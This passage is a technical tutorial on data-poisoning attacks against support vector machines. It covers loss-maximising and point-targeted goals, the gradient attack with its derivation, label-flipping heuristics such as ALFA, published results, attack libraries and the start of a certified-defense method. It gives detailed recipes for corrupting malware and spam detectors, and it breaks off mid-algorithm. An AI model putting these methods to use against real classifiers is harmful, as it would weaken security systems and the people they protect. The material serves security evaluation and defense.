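# Poisoning a support vector machine: maximising hinge loss compared with misclassifying one chosen point

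## Support vector machines, poisoning and the two attack goals

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. SVMs have long been used in computer security. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering among their uses. In these settings, malicious inputs are labelled +1 and benign ones −1.

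In a data poisoning attack on a support vector machine (SVM), the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples so that the trained SVM makes errors that suit the attacker. Each inserted or altered example is called a poison point, including a genuine example whose label the attacker has flipped.

A loss-maximising attack is meant to make the SVM perform worse overall. A point-targeted attack is meant to change the label the SVM gives to one input chosen in advance, such as a piece of malware the attacker plans to send, and the SVM may still classify everything else correctly. The attacker adds nothing to that input when sending it. In backdoor poisoning, by contrast, the model learns to misclassify any input that contains a special trigger pattern, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes.

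### Training a soft-margin SVM

An SVM gives every input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score decides the class. In the linear case, the score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the classes. Many boundaries might separate the training examples, and training selects the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example on either side.

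Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the usual soft-margin SVM tolerates violations of the margin at a price. Training solves this problem:

minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Half the squared norm of the weights is small when the margin is wide. The sum is the total hinge loss on the training examples, and the penalty setting C determines how much weight that loss gets relative to the width of the margin.

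Hinge loss depends on an input's score, not just on whether the SVM labels it correctly. For a malicious input, with y = +1, the loss is zero at a score of 1.5 and 0.7 at a score of 0.3, although the SVM labels the input correctly in both cases. At −0.3 the label is wrong and the loss is 1.3, and at −2 the loss is 3. An attacker can therefore add 1.7 to the total loss without causing a new error by moving one misclassified input from −0.3 to −2, whereas moving three inputs from 0.3 to −0.3 adds 1.8 and causes three errors.

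The same training problem has a second form, the dual, which is more useful for thinking about poison. It assigns one weight αᵢ to each training example instead of one to each feature, and the score becomes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,  with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

Here K is the kernel, a function that measures how alike two inputs are. The linear kernel is the inner product xᵢ·x and gives the flat boundary. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate controlled by γ. Each training example therefore mostly affects the scores of inputs near it, which allows the boundary to curve.

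The dual weights sort the training data into three groups:

- Reserve points have αᵢ = 0. They lie on the correct side, beyond the margin (yᵢ f(xᵢ) > 1), and deleting one would leave the SVM as it was.
- Margin support vectors have a weight strictly between 0 and C and lie exactly on the margin (yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1).
- Error support vectors have αᵢ = C and violate the margin (yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1). The name is slightly misleading, because a point inside the margin but on its own side still gets the right label.

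A poison point that ends up as a reserve point has no effect on the classifier, so the attacker needs examples whose labels conflict with the boundary that the clean data would produce. No example can have a weight above C, however extreme it is, so a poison point xₚ directly contributes at most C|K(xₚ, x)| to the score of an input x. With an RBF kernel, this bound is never more than C and shrinks as x gets farther from xₚ. With a linear kernel, the inner product grows with the feature values, so capping the features matters as much as capping the weight.

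Suppose that C = 1, that a malicious input has a clean score of 0.6, and that the attacker places a benign-labelled poison point whose RBF kernel similarity to that input is 0.8. The poison point can directly subtract up to 0.8 from the score, which would take it to −0.2 and flip the label. But the other weights change too. Because Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, new weight on the benign side requires either more weight on malicious examples or less on other benign ones, and b also shifts. The final score may be well above or below −0.2, and the only sure way to find out is to retrain.

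### How poison reaches the training data

An attacker rarely has write access to a company's training database, so they usually supply data that the defender then collects. Malware analysts gather samples with honeypots, machines left vulnerable on purpose so that attackers will infect them, and an attacker can send a honeypot any file they like. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, describe another route, user feedback. PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware, let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, and a malicious user could dispute correct ones. Systems that train on user data may be even easier to poison. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives the example of an attacker who only has to open an account.

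Retraining keeps these openings available to an attacker. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that security systems typically retrain learners such as SVMs periodically on new input. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes this as a loop in which the classifier labels incoming data, the defender adds those data to the training set, and a new classifier is trained. Data that an attacker sends now may therefore affect how the system classifies later data. An attacker cannot use this route against an SVM that is trained once on vetted data and never updated.

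The route also determines what the attacker can control. False feedback changes a label but not the features. An attacker who sends a file to a honeypot chooses its features, but the defender assigns the label, which will probably be "malicious". Researchers disagree about which case is realistic. Muñoz-González and colleagues hold that poisoners do not typically control labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume nearly the reverse, that features are hard to contaminate, while labels from outside sources are often wrong anyway and easy to corrupt. Either assumption can be right, depending on the pipeline, so someone assessing a particular SVM should check where its data and labels come from.

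### Which error, and on how many inputs

The standard vocabulary for attacker goals comes from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Malicious is the positive class, so a false positive is a benign input that the classifier labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input that it labels benign. The taxonomy has three axes. The influence axis separates attacks on training, called causative, from attacks that look for existing mistakes in a trained classifier without changing it. Poisoning is causative by definition, so only the other two axes distinguish poisoning attacks from one another.

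One axis is the security violation. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to cause false negatives so that hostile input gets through. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to deny normal service, usually by causing false positives that block legitimate input. (Later versions of the taxonomy add privacy violations, which aren't relevant here.) The other axis is specificity, which Barreno and colleagues treat as a spectrum from targeted attacks on a particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. A spammer who needs any one of a dozen variants of a message to get through falls between the two.

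The axes are independent, so poisoning has four basic forms. Biggio and colleagues, in the 2014 chapter, work through them for a detector of malicious PDF files:

| | Integrity: the attacker wants false negatives | Availability: the attacker wants false positives |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Add benign PDFs that contain the features of one particular piece of malware | Add malware that contains the features of a particular set of benign PDFs |
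| **Indiscriminate** | Add benign PDFs that contain features of malware in general | Add malware that contains features common to benign PDFs |

In each of these recipes, the poison has the label that the attacker wants the classifier to assign wrongly, which is benign for false negatives and malicious for false positives.

In a targeted integrity attack, or targeted evasion, the attacker seeks a false negative on one particular malicious input. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who wants to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that uses only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the defender labels the harmless message benign and retrains the filter, it becomes more likely to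 let the pitch through. The filter must retrain before the campaign starts, and the trick works less well for a message full of words that strongly indicate spam.

A targeted attack can aim to cause false positives on chosen legitimate messages, rather than to evade detection. For example, a merchant might want a rival's filter to discard orders from customers. Barreno and his co-workers built such an attack against SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores words by how often they appear in spam and in legitimate mail. Their focused attack puts words from one expected legitimate email into spam, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Barreno's thesis reports that this can keep victims from receiving specific messages 90% of the time. It also describes an indiscriminate counterpart, the dictionary attack, which fills spam with a huge vocabulary and can make the filter unusable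 with control of 1% of the training messages. Both attacks are meant to cause false positives and differ only in specificity. SpamBayes is not an SVM, so neither percentage carries over to SVMs, but the two attacks show that specificity and type of error vary separately.

Usage has drifted since then, so readers need to check each paper's definitions. Huang and colleagues define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both types that the system becomes useless, whereas Barreno and colleagues emphasised false positives. Gupta and colleagues define indiscriminate attacks as those that aim to raise overall loss, regardless of the kind of error. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that some authors call an attack targeted when it aims for a specific wrong class. With only two classes, this distinction disappears because a misclassified input can only be assigned to the other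 class.

In these terms, an attack that maximises hinge loss is indiscriminate and is not restricted to one type of error. An attack that aims to misclassify one chosen point is targeted, and the type of error it causes depends on whether that point is malicious or benign.

### One formulation for both attacks

Both goals fit the same mathematical template, a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation problem. Write D for the clean training data, P for the set of poison points, and fₚ for the score function of the SVM after it has trained on D and P together. The attacker then solves:

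choose P within the budget to maximise A(fₚ), where fₚ minimises the SVM objective on D ∪ P

The inner level is ordinary training, which the defender runs without knowing about the attack. The outer level is the attacker's problem, subject to a budget and any limits on feature values. The attacks differ only in the function A.

For a loss-maximising attack, A is the summed hinge loss on a validation set, a separate sample of clean inputs xₖ with their true labels yₖ:

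A = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₚ(xₖ))

The attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) maximises the SVM's hinge loss on a validation set, which represents the inputs the SVM will receive in use. Loss on the training data would be a poor substitute because the attacker wants errors on new inputs.

For a point-targeted attack with target xₜ and desired label y′, the attacker wants the loss under the desired label to be small, so A carries a minus sign:

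A = −max(0, 1 − y′ fₚ(xₜ))

Muñoz-González and colleagues obtain this kind of objective from the general one by replacing the true labels with labels the attacker chooses and reversing the sign. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the result as a min-min problem, because attacker and learner now both minimise a loss. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) applies the same template to models that predict numbers, where the attacker's objective is again evaluated on either a representative validation set or a few chosen points. *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2017) studies the targeted goal for an SVM that learns continuously.

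With hinge loss, minimising the target's loss under the desired label works better than maximising its loss under the true label. Suppose the target is malicious and has a clean score of 2.5. Its true-label loss stays at zero until the score drops below 1, so small changes to the poison don't affect the objective, and the attacker can't tell which changes help. The loss under the desired label −1 starts at 3.5 and falls as the score falls. The label flips once the score drops below zero, when this loss is just under 1, so the attacker doesn't need to reduce the loss to zero.

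The point-targeted objective above has no term for any other input, so the poison could ruin the SVM's accuracy everywhere, which would defeat an attacker who hopes to go unnoticed. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest including other inputs in the objective with their correct labels, so that it also penalises errors on those inputs.

The two-level problem is hard because A depends on the poison only through the retrained SVM, so each candidate set P requires, in principle, its own training run. The poison points also interact, so the best single point may not belong to the best set of ten. An attacker can choose the points one at a time, in small batches or all together.

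### What a test of each attack should report

A result means little without its test conditions, so under the framework of Biggio and colleagues (again the 2014 chapter), the tester states what the attacker knows and can change. Knowledge can cover the training data, the features and the learned parameters, while the possible changes are defined by how many examples the attacker can alter, in which class, which features, and how far. Assuming full knowledge gives the worst case, and a second run in which the attacker has only a substitute data set is closer to practice. The tester should give the budget both as a count and as a share of the training set, since placing 10 poison points among 100 examples is a very different task from placing 10 among 10,000. For an SVM, the tester should also report the kernel and C, because they bound the direct effect of each point. The framework also includes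 resampling the data, so that the result does not depend on one lucky split.

For a loss-maximising attack, the tester should report the average hinge loss, the false positive rate and the false negative rate before and after poisoning, all measured on test data that the attacker did not use to choose the poison. The two error rates are needed because hinge loss can rise without any new errors, and overall accuracy does not show whether the SVM has begun to block legitimate traffic or to admit malware, which have very different consequences.

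Average figures of this kind are almost useless for a point-targeted attack, because misclassifying one more input in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The main measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the target received the desired label at the stated budget. False positives and false negatives need separate success rates because they correspond to different attackers. The tester should also say whether the attacker knew the exact target, because Cinà and colleagues caution that an attack designed for one input should not be expected to work on others, even of the same class.

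An average success rate can mislead. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 point-targeted attacks on image classifiers, using 100 pictures of planes with nine wrong labels each. Poison made up 1% of the training set, and each attack had eight trials. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials. The classifiers were neural networks, so these figures don't show how often an SVM would fail. The uneven spread is still a good reason to publish results for each target and explain how the targets were selected. With an SVM, it is also easy to list each target's clean score, so readers can see whether the successful attacks were all on inputs already close to the boundary.

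Gupta and colleagues look for the smallest number of label flips in the training data needed for a linear classifier to give the target the desired label, rather than fixing a budget and counting successes. This gives a figure for each input, which suits an owner with a short list of inputs that must be classified correctly. Whichever measure the tester uses, they should also report the error rates on all other inputs, since the owner would probably notice an attack that changes the target's classification by making the whole classifier inaccurate.

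## Computing the gradient attack on validation hinge loss

An attacker who wants to raise an SVM's validation hinge loss could in principle try every possible poison point and retrain the SVM each time. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2012 over a grid of positions to map the loss for data with two features, but it is impractical with the hundreds of features in an image or a file. Their algorithm instead starts with one poison point and moves it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

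### The algorithm

The attacker copies an example from the attacked class and flips the label of the copy. To poison with the benign label, for instance, they copy a malicious example and label it benign. The label then stays fixed while the attacker adjusts the features, repeating these steps:

1. Retrain the SVM on the clean data plus the poison point.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation hinge loss with respect to the poison point's features.
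3. Scale the gradient to length 1 and move the point a small fixed distance t along it.
4. If the point has left the allowed range of feature values, bring it back to the edge.
5. Stop if the move raised the loss by less than a small threshold ε.

The 2012 version retrains with an incremental SVM, a method from Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio that updates an existing solution instead of starting again. Biggio and colleagues note in the 2014 chapter that ordinary retraining also works if the data set is small enough. An attacker who wants several poison points runs the procedure once for each, and both publications leave optimising several points jointly to future work.

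Step 2 is the hard part. One could estimate the gradient by finite differences, nudging each feature up and down, retraining the SVM both times and comparing the losses. *SVM Poisoning*, an independent reimplementation for linear SVMs, first did this, then switched to an explicit formula to avoid the extra training. Finite differences need two retrained SVMs per feature, or 1,568 for a single step on a 784-pixel image, whereas the formula needs one retrained SVM and the solution of a fairly small set of linear equations.

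### Deriving the gradient

Write xₚ, yₚ and αₚ for the poison point, its label and its dual weight, and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the features of xₚ. Validation inputs with zero hinge loss contribute nothing, so the method drops them. For the others the loss is 1 − yₖ fₚ(xₖ), and the gradient of the total is

∇L = −Σₖ yₖ ∇fₚ(xₖ)

where k runs over the validation inputs with positive loss. Moving the poison point changes each of these scores directly, through the kernel, and also indirectly, because retraining adjusts the other dual weights and the offset b:

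∇fₚ(xₖ) = αₚ yₚ ∇K(xₚ, xₖ) + Σₛ yₛ K(xₛ, xₖ) ∇αₛ + ∇b

Here s runs over only the margin support vectors. Reserve points keep a weight of 0 and error support vectors keep a weight of C, so neither group contributes to the sum. The poison point is normally an error support vector, since it sits among examples with the opposite label, so αₚ stays at C.

The unknowns are ∇αₛ and ∇b. They follow from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every optimal SVM solution satisfies. Two of these conditions are equalities: margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, and the weights multiplied by their labels sum to zero. Both must still hold after a tiny move of the poison point and the retraining that follows. A margin support vector's score therefore cannot change, so for every s

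Σᵣ yᵣ K(xᵣ, xₛ) ∇αᵣ + ∇b = −αₚ yₚ ∇K(xₚ, xₛ)

and Σᵣ yᵣ ∇αᵣ = 0, where r also runs over the margin support vectors. With m margin support vectors, this gives m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns for each feature. The coefficients on the left are the same for all features, so one matrix inversion serves for the whole gradient. Solving the system and substituting the result gives

∇L = −αₚ yₚ Σₖ yₖ [ ∇K(xₚ, xₖ) − Σₛ aₖₛ ∇K(xₚ, xₛ) ]

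For each validation input xₖ, the numbers aₖₛ and one further unknown, cₖ, solve a linear system with the same matrix: Σᵣ aₖᵣ K(xᵣ, xₛ) + cₖ = K(xₛ, xₖ) for every s, and Σₛ aₖₛ = 1. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of moving the poison point, and the second is the part of that effect that retraining cancels.

The poison point's position enters the formula explicitly only through the kernel derivatives. For the two kernels introduced earlier these are:

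- Linear kernel: ∇K(xₚ, xᵢ) = xᵢ
- RBF kernel: ∇K(xₚ, xᵢ) = 2γ K(xₚ, xᵢ)(xᵢ − xₚ)

The linear kernel's derivative doesn't depend on where the poison point is, so the gradient stays constant until some example changes group or some validation input starts or stops incurring loss. The RBF kernel's derivative points from the poison point towards xᵢ. It is largest at a distance of 1/√(2γ) and approaches zero farther away, so the gradient gives little guidance for a poison point that starts far from all the data.

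The gradient formulas printed in the original 2012 paper and 2014 chapter lack the leading minus sign that the definition of hinge loss requires, so a literal implementation would reduce the loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a compact matrix version that includes the minus sign, but it is correct only if the poison point's dual weight carries the sign of its label. The 2012 paper's kernel derivatives also contain an extra factor t, the step size, and its RBF kernel uses γ/2 where the 2014 chapter uses γ.

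A small example with a linear kernel and C = 1 illustrates the formula. The clean data are malicious examples at (1, 0) and (0, 0) and a benign example at (−1, 0), and the attacker adds a benign-labelled poison point at (0.5, 0). After training, the score of an input equals its first feature. The examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are margin support vectors, each with a weight of 0.75, and the other two points have the maximum weight of 1.

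A malicious validation input at (0.5, 2) has a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. With a linear kernel, the sum Σₛ aₖₛ xₛ is the point closest to the validation input on the line through the two margin support vectors, which is (0.5, 0). The bracket and the gradient of the loss therefore both equal (0.5, 2) − (0.5, 0) = (0, 2). Moving the poison point up by 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.2. Retraining confirms this. The score becomes the first feature minus 0.1 times the second, so the input's score falls to 0.3 and its loss rises to 0.7. Moving the poison point slightly to the left or right does not change any score, because the weights of the two margin support vectors change to compensate.

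### Why the steps have to be small

The derivation assumes that reserve points, margin support vectors and error support vectors stay in their groups. When an example changes groups, the equations change, and the old gradient no longer describes how the SVM will respond.

The same example shows that the gradient can then be misleading. At (0.5, 0) it has no horizontal component, yet moving the poison point far enough to the right increases the validation loss. As the point moves right, the weights of the two margin support vectors rise until both reach C at (1, 0). They then become error support vectors and can't compensate any further. Moving the poison point another 0.5 to the right cuts the SVM's weight on the first feature from 1 to 0.5. If b stays at 0, which is one of a range of equally good values at that point, the validation input's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its loss rises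 from 0.5 to 0.75, although it is still classified correctly.

Biggio and colleagues found it difficult to work out the largest step that would leave the groups intact, so they fixed t at a small constant. They also rejected line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best, because updating the SVM after a long step can take a lot of computation. Demontis and colleagues use line search, with up to 20 trials per step, and report that their attacks typically converge after about a hundred steps. Although the gradient is still valid only over short distances, line search checks the actual loss after retraining, so it can reject a step that doesn't increase the loss.

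The step size t and the stopping threshold ε need to be set together. A single step raises the loss by roughly t times the length of the gradient, so dividing t by ten without lowering ε may stop the attack while the loss is still rising.

### Starting points, stalls and local maxima

The whole gradient is multiplied by αₚ, so if the poison point becomes a reserve point, αₚ and the gradient are both zero and the point can't move again. *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, Biggio and Demontis's source code for a later implementation, returns a gradient of zero in this case. The attack stops when the loss stops rising, which happens whether the point has stalled or the attack has succeeded. A tester should therefore confirm that the finished point's dual weight, αₚ, is positive before recording the result.

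The attack stalls when the SVM classifies the poison point as its false label says and the point lies outside the margin. Biggio and colleagues warn that this can happen if the starting point is too close to the attacking class. For instance, a benign-labelled copy of a borderline malicious example may need only a few steps to end up among the benign examples, where its label no longer conflicts with the boundary. A copy from deep inside the malicious class is a safer start. If the poison point lies exactly on the margin, its own weight changes as it moves. The formula above ignores this change, so the gradient is only approximate.

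Even without a stall, the attack may finish at a poor local maximum. The validation loss is not concave in the poison point's position, so it can have several peaks, and gradient ascent climbs the nearest one. Attackers usually run the attack from several starting points and keep the best result. These restarts make a real difference to the published numbers, so a test report should give the number of restarts as well as the number of poison points.

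### Which poison points are allowed

With a linear kernel, the attacker can often increase the damage just by moving the poison point farther from the boundary on the wrong side. The validation loss still has an upper bound when the clean data contains both classes, so it is too strong, taken literally, to call the linear error surface unbounded, as Biggio and colleagues do and as *SVM Poisoning* also observes. Training can always choose w = 0 and b = 0, where each example adds C to the objective, so ½‖w‖² can never exceed C times the number of training examples. This bounds the weights and, with both classes present, also b and the validation loss. But the bound is usually far too loose to protect anyone, and without limits on feature values, the attack may move the poison point to values that no real input would have.

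The 2014 version of the algorithm therefore gives each feature a lower and an upper bound, which together form a box. Pixels have natural bounds, black and white, but for other data the tester has to choose them. For PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues represented each file by its counts of certain keywords and capped every count at 100, roughly the 95th percentile. A defender who enforces such a cap before training also limits how far out a poison point can go.

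File formats impose further limits. Removing an object from a PDF can easily corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker can raise keyword counts much more freely than lower them. Biggio and colleagues applied this rule to malware disguised at classification time, and it would apply equally to a poison PDF. A tester can build such rules into step 4 by moving the point back to the nearest permitted position after each update.

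Even when a set of feature values is permitted, the attacker needs a real PDF or email that produces those values, and for many feature sets nobody has a reliable way to construct one. The 2014 chapter suggests altering the real object at every step so that its features come as close as possible to the values given by the gradient step. The attacker also needs the defender to accept the chosen label, which Biggio and colleagues call an important practical limitation. Results from the unrestricted algorithm are therefore best read as showing what an unusually well-placed attacker could do.

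### What the experiments found

The first test in the 2012 paper used artificial data with two features. Each class followed a Gaussian with a variance of 0.6 in each direction, the negative class centred at (−1.5, 0) and the positive at (1.5, 0). There were 25 training and 500 validation examples per class, and C was 1. Biggio and colleagues relabelled one positive example as negative and used the algorithm to move it.

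With a linear kernel, the poison point moved to a corner of the allowed box, which ran from −4 to 4 on both features. It stopped there because it had reached the edge of the box, not because the loss had peaked. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the area examined. For each kernel, the maps of loss and error looked similar, which supports using hinge loss as a stand-in for error, at least on data this simple. The two publications both give γ as 0.5 but define the RBF kernel differently, which matters for anyone repeating that run.

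The better-known results are for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and C = 1. They used the 784 pixel values as features and measured the error on about 2,000 separate test images per digit. In the runs shown, a single poison point, just under 1% of the poisoned training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

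The algorithm caused much of that damage, since each run began with a plain label flip and the error rose well above that starting level as the point moved. The images also changed recognisably. The foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened, the lower part of a 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder, and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a faint ring around it.

The 2014 chapter states that each of these runs was the best of five restarts, which the 2012 paper does not mention. In a second experiment, Biggio and colleagues used no restarts and averaged over many random training and validation sets. The attacker then had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. Those averages better indicate what an attacker should expect from one attempt. But an attacker who knows the training data can restart as often as they like, so the single-point result is still relevant to the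 worst case.

Even the averages are rough, because the results varied a great deal from run to run, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small data sets. Validation error was also generally higher than test error. They cite the smaller sample here too, but some gap is to be expected anyway, because the algorithm chose the poison point to raise the loss on those same validation images.

Neither publication splits the MNIST errors by class. With equal numbers of each digit, an overall error of 20% could mean that the SVM misread 20% of both digits, or 40% of one and none of the other. The published results can't show which happened. (Which class tends to suffer is a separate question, taken up later.)

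Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) later repeated the attack with more data in *The Hammer and the Nut*, using 400 training images and 1,000 validation images on 9 v 8 and 4 v 0. Accuracy fell steadily as they added poison, and the SVM was less robust at C = 100 than at C = 1. This fits the formula, in which the gradient is proportional to αₚ and αₚ can be as large as C. Computing 100 poison points, or 20% of the poisoned training set, took about 123 to 168 seconds on average, so computing time is unlikely to deter an attacker for an SVM of this size. A simpler heuristic that avoids the two-level problem took about 11 seconds.

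The attack can also be fairly weak. SecML's software tutorial *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* applies it to an RBF SVM trained on 100 examples from two overlapping clusters. Twenty poison points lowered accuracy on 100 test examples from 94% to 88%. The kernel was narrow (γ = 10, with both features scaled to 0–1), so each poison point probably affected only the area around it.

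### Software

Two open-source Python libraries include the attack. The more actively maintained is probably the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose PoisoningAttackSVM class works with scikit-learn SVMs. The user supplies the training and validation data, the step size, the stopping threshold and the maximum number of steps. The latest version listed on its pepy.tech page is 1.20.1, from July 2025.

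The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's example notebook is a poor template for a security test. It adds one poison point to 68 training examples from the Iris data set, and accuracy doesn't change on either the training data or the ten test examples. With a step size of 0.001 and a limit of 100 steps, the poison point can move only about 0.1, although each feature is allowed to range from 0 to 10. The notebook also passes the test examples to the attack as its validation data, so even a fall in accuracy would have been hard to interpret.

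The other library is SecML, from the University of Cagliari group behind the original attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2019) present it in *secml* as a general tool for security evaluation. Its SVM attack uses the corrected gradient from Demontis and colleagues. It also accepts a separate bound for each feature and a limit on how far the poison point may move from its starting position. To handle awkward cases, Biggio and Demontis add a tiny constant to the matrix before inverting it and use the direct term alone when no margin support vectors remain.

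SecML is the better choice for reproducing the published method, but it may take more work to install. Its project page still labels it alpha software and lists Python 3.6 to 3.8, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded the library's last code change in June 2025. With either library, a tester can check the gradient by comparing a few of its components with finite differences. The two should agree closely as long as no training example changes group.

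## Other ways to maximise the loss

The gradient attack assumes that the attacker can set the features of each poison point, and it retrains the SVM each time it moves a point slightly. Other attacks aim to raise the loss over all inputs, but they suit attackers who can change only labels, or testers who need to place thousands of points. One of them also gives an upper bound on the damage, which the gradient attack cannot provide.

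### Flipping labels only

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, study an attacker who can change only labels and has to choose which ones to flip. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of training example i and 0 otherwise, let cᵢ be the cost of that flip, and let B be the most the attacker can spend. The attacker solves:

choose z to maximise Σ max(0, 1 − y f_z(x)) over a test set, subject to Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B

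Here f_z is the score function of the SVM after training on the labels yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). Trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core machine.

Their heuristic, ALFA, solves an easier problem. It looks for a set of flipped labels that the clean SVM f fits badly but a new SVM f′ fits well:

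minimise over z and f′:  ½‖w′‖² + C · Σᵢ [hᵢ(f′) − hᵢ(f)]

where w′ holds the weights of f′, and hᵢ is the hinge loss on example i under its label after any flip. Suppose C = 1 and a malicious example has a clean score of 2. Once the attacker labels it benign, its loss under f is 3. If f′ gives it a score of −1, its loss under f′ is zero, so it contributes −3 to the sum. An example with a clean score of 0.2 can contribute −1.2 at best. ALFA therefore prefers to flip examples that the clean SVM classifies confidently, provided that a retrained SVM can fit the new labels. An SVM that fits those labels well should do badly on the true ones.

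The procedure alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Train the clean SVM and record each example's hinge loss under both possible labels.
2. Hold f′ fixed and choose the flips that lower the objective most. This is a linear program in which a label may be partly flipped.
3. Hold the flips fixed and retrain f′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling, then flip the labels with the largest values of z until the budget runs out.

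ALFA usually takes 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 examples. In the first round there is no f′ yet, so ALFA sets the losses under f′ to zero and picks the examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly with the largest scores. This is almost the same as furthest-first, a much simpler rule that flips the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary.

Xiao and colleagues compared the two on ten public data sets, along with random flips and a nearest-first rule. They set C to 1, used 200 training examples and 800 test examples with equal numbers in each class, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. The table gives the share of training labels each method had to flip to raise the test error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The medians are calculated from the published results for the ten data sets.

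| Method | Linear kernel: median (range) | RBF kernel: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.1% (37.0–47.0%) | 27.5% (6.6–41.8%) |
| Nearest-first | 72.5% (51.6–82.6%) | 66.6% (36.8–84.4%) |
| Furthest-first | 25.9% (17.1–45.8%) | 13.9% (4.3–31.6%) |
| ALFA | 26.5% (17.3–44.2%) | 9.7% (2.2–22.3%) |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other methods with both kernels. Their results support this for the RBF kernel, where ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets. With a linear kernel, however, furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four data sets and tied with it on a fifth, so someone testing a linear SVM can reasonably start with furthest-first and run ALFA as a check.

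Some of the smallest budgets make the attack look stronger than it was. On the covtype data, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels to raise the RBF SVM's error to 50%, but the plotted error rates for that SVM are all at least 35%, so the flips added at most 15 percentage points. The results on artificial data are better evidence of the attack's strength because the clean SVMs were accurate. With 20 flips among 100 training examples, ALFA raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

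The size of the training set also matters for RBF SVMs. On the connect-4 data, the share of labels that ALFA needed to flip rose from 2.8% with 100 training examples to 6.8% with 300, whereas for linear SVMs the share stayed roughly constant. A test on a small training set may therefore make an RBF SVM trained on more data look more fragile than it is. Xiao and colleagues don't report the width of the RBF kernel, so these results are hard to reproduce exactly.

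ALFA also badly damaged an SVM that used the kernel correction from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), although that SVM withstood random label noise. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014) studied the same problem for linear and non-linear SVMs and again used heuristics to keep the computation manageable.

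Label flipping is the right test when labels come from users or outside annotators and the features are hard to tamper with. It gives little information about an attacker who can also choose the features, since that attacker can place points where no genuine example lies.

### The min-max game and its certificate

If the attacker can choose features and add thousands of points, moving each point by gradient steps is slow, and even a thorough run doesn't show how much more a better attack could achieve. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) addresses both problems with a single computation. It treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker repeatedly adds the worst allowed point and the learner adjusts to it.

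The attacker may use any point in an allowed region F, which is set by the limits on feature values and by any filter that removes outliers before training. Write n for the number of clean examples and r for the number of poison points per clean example. (When r = 0.3, poison makes up 23% of the combined training set.) For any weights w of a linear SVM, define

U(w) = average hinge loss on the clean data + r · (highest hinge loss of any point in F)

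Starting from w = 0, the algorithm repeats these steps rn times:

1. Find the point in F, with its label, that has the highest hinge loss under the current w, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute U(w) and keep the lowest value found so far.
3. Move w a small step in the direction that lowers U(w), without letting its length exceed a fixed limit.

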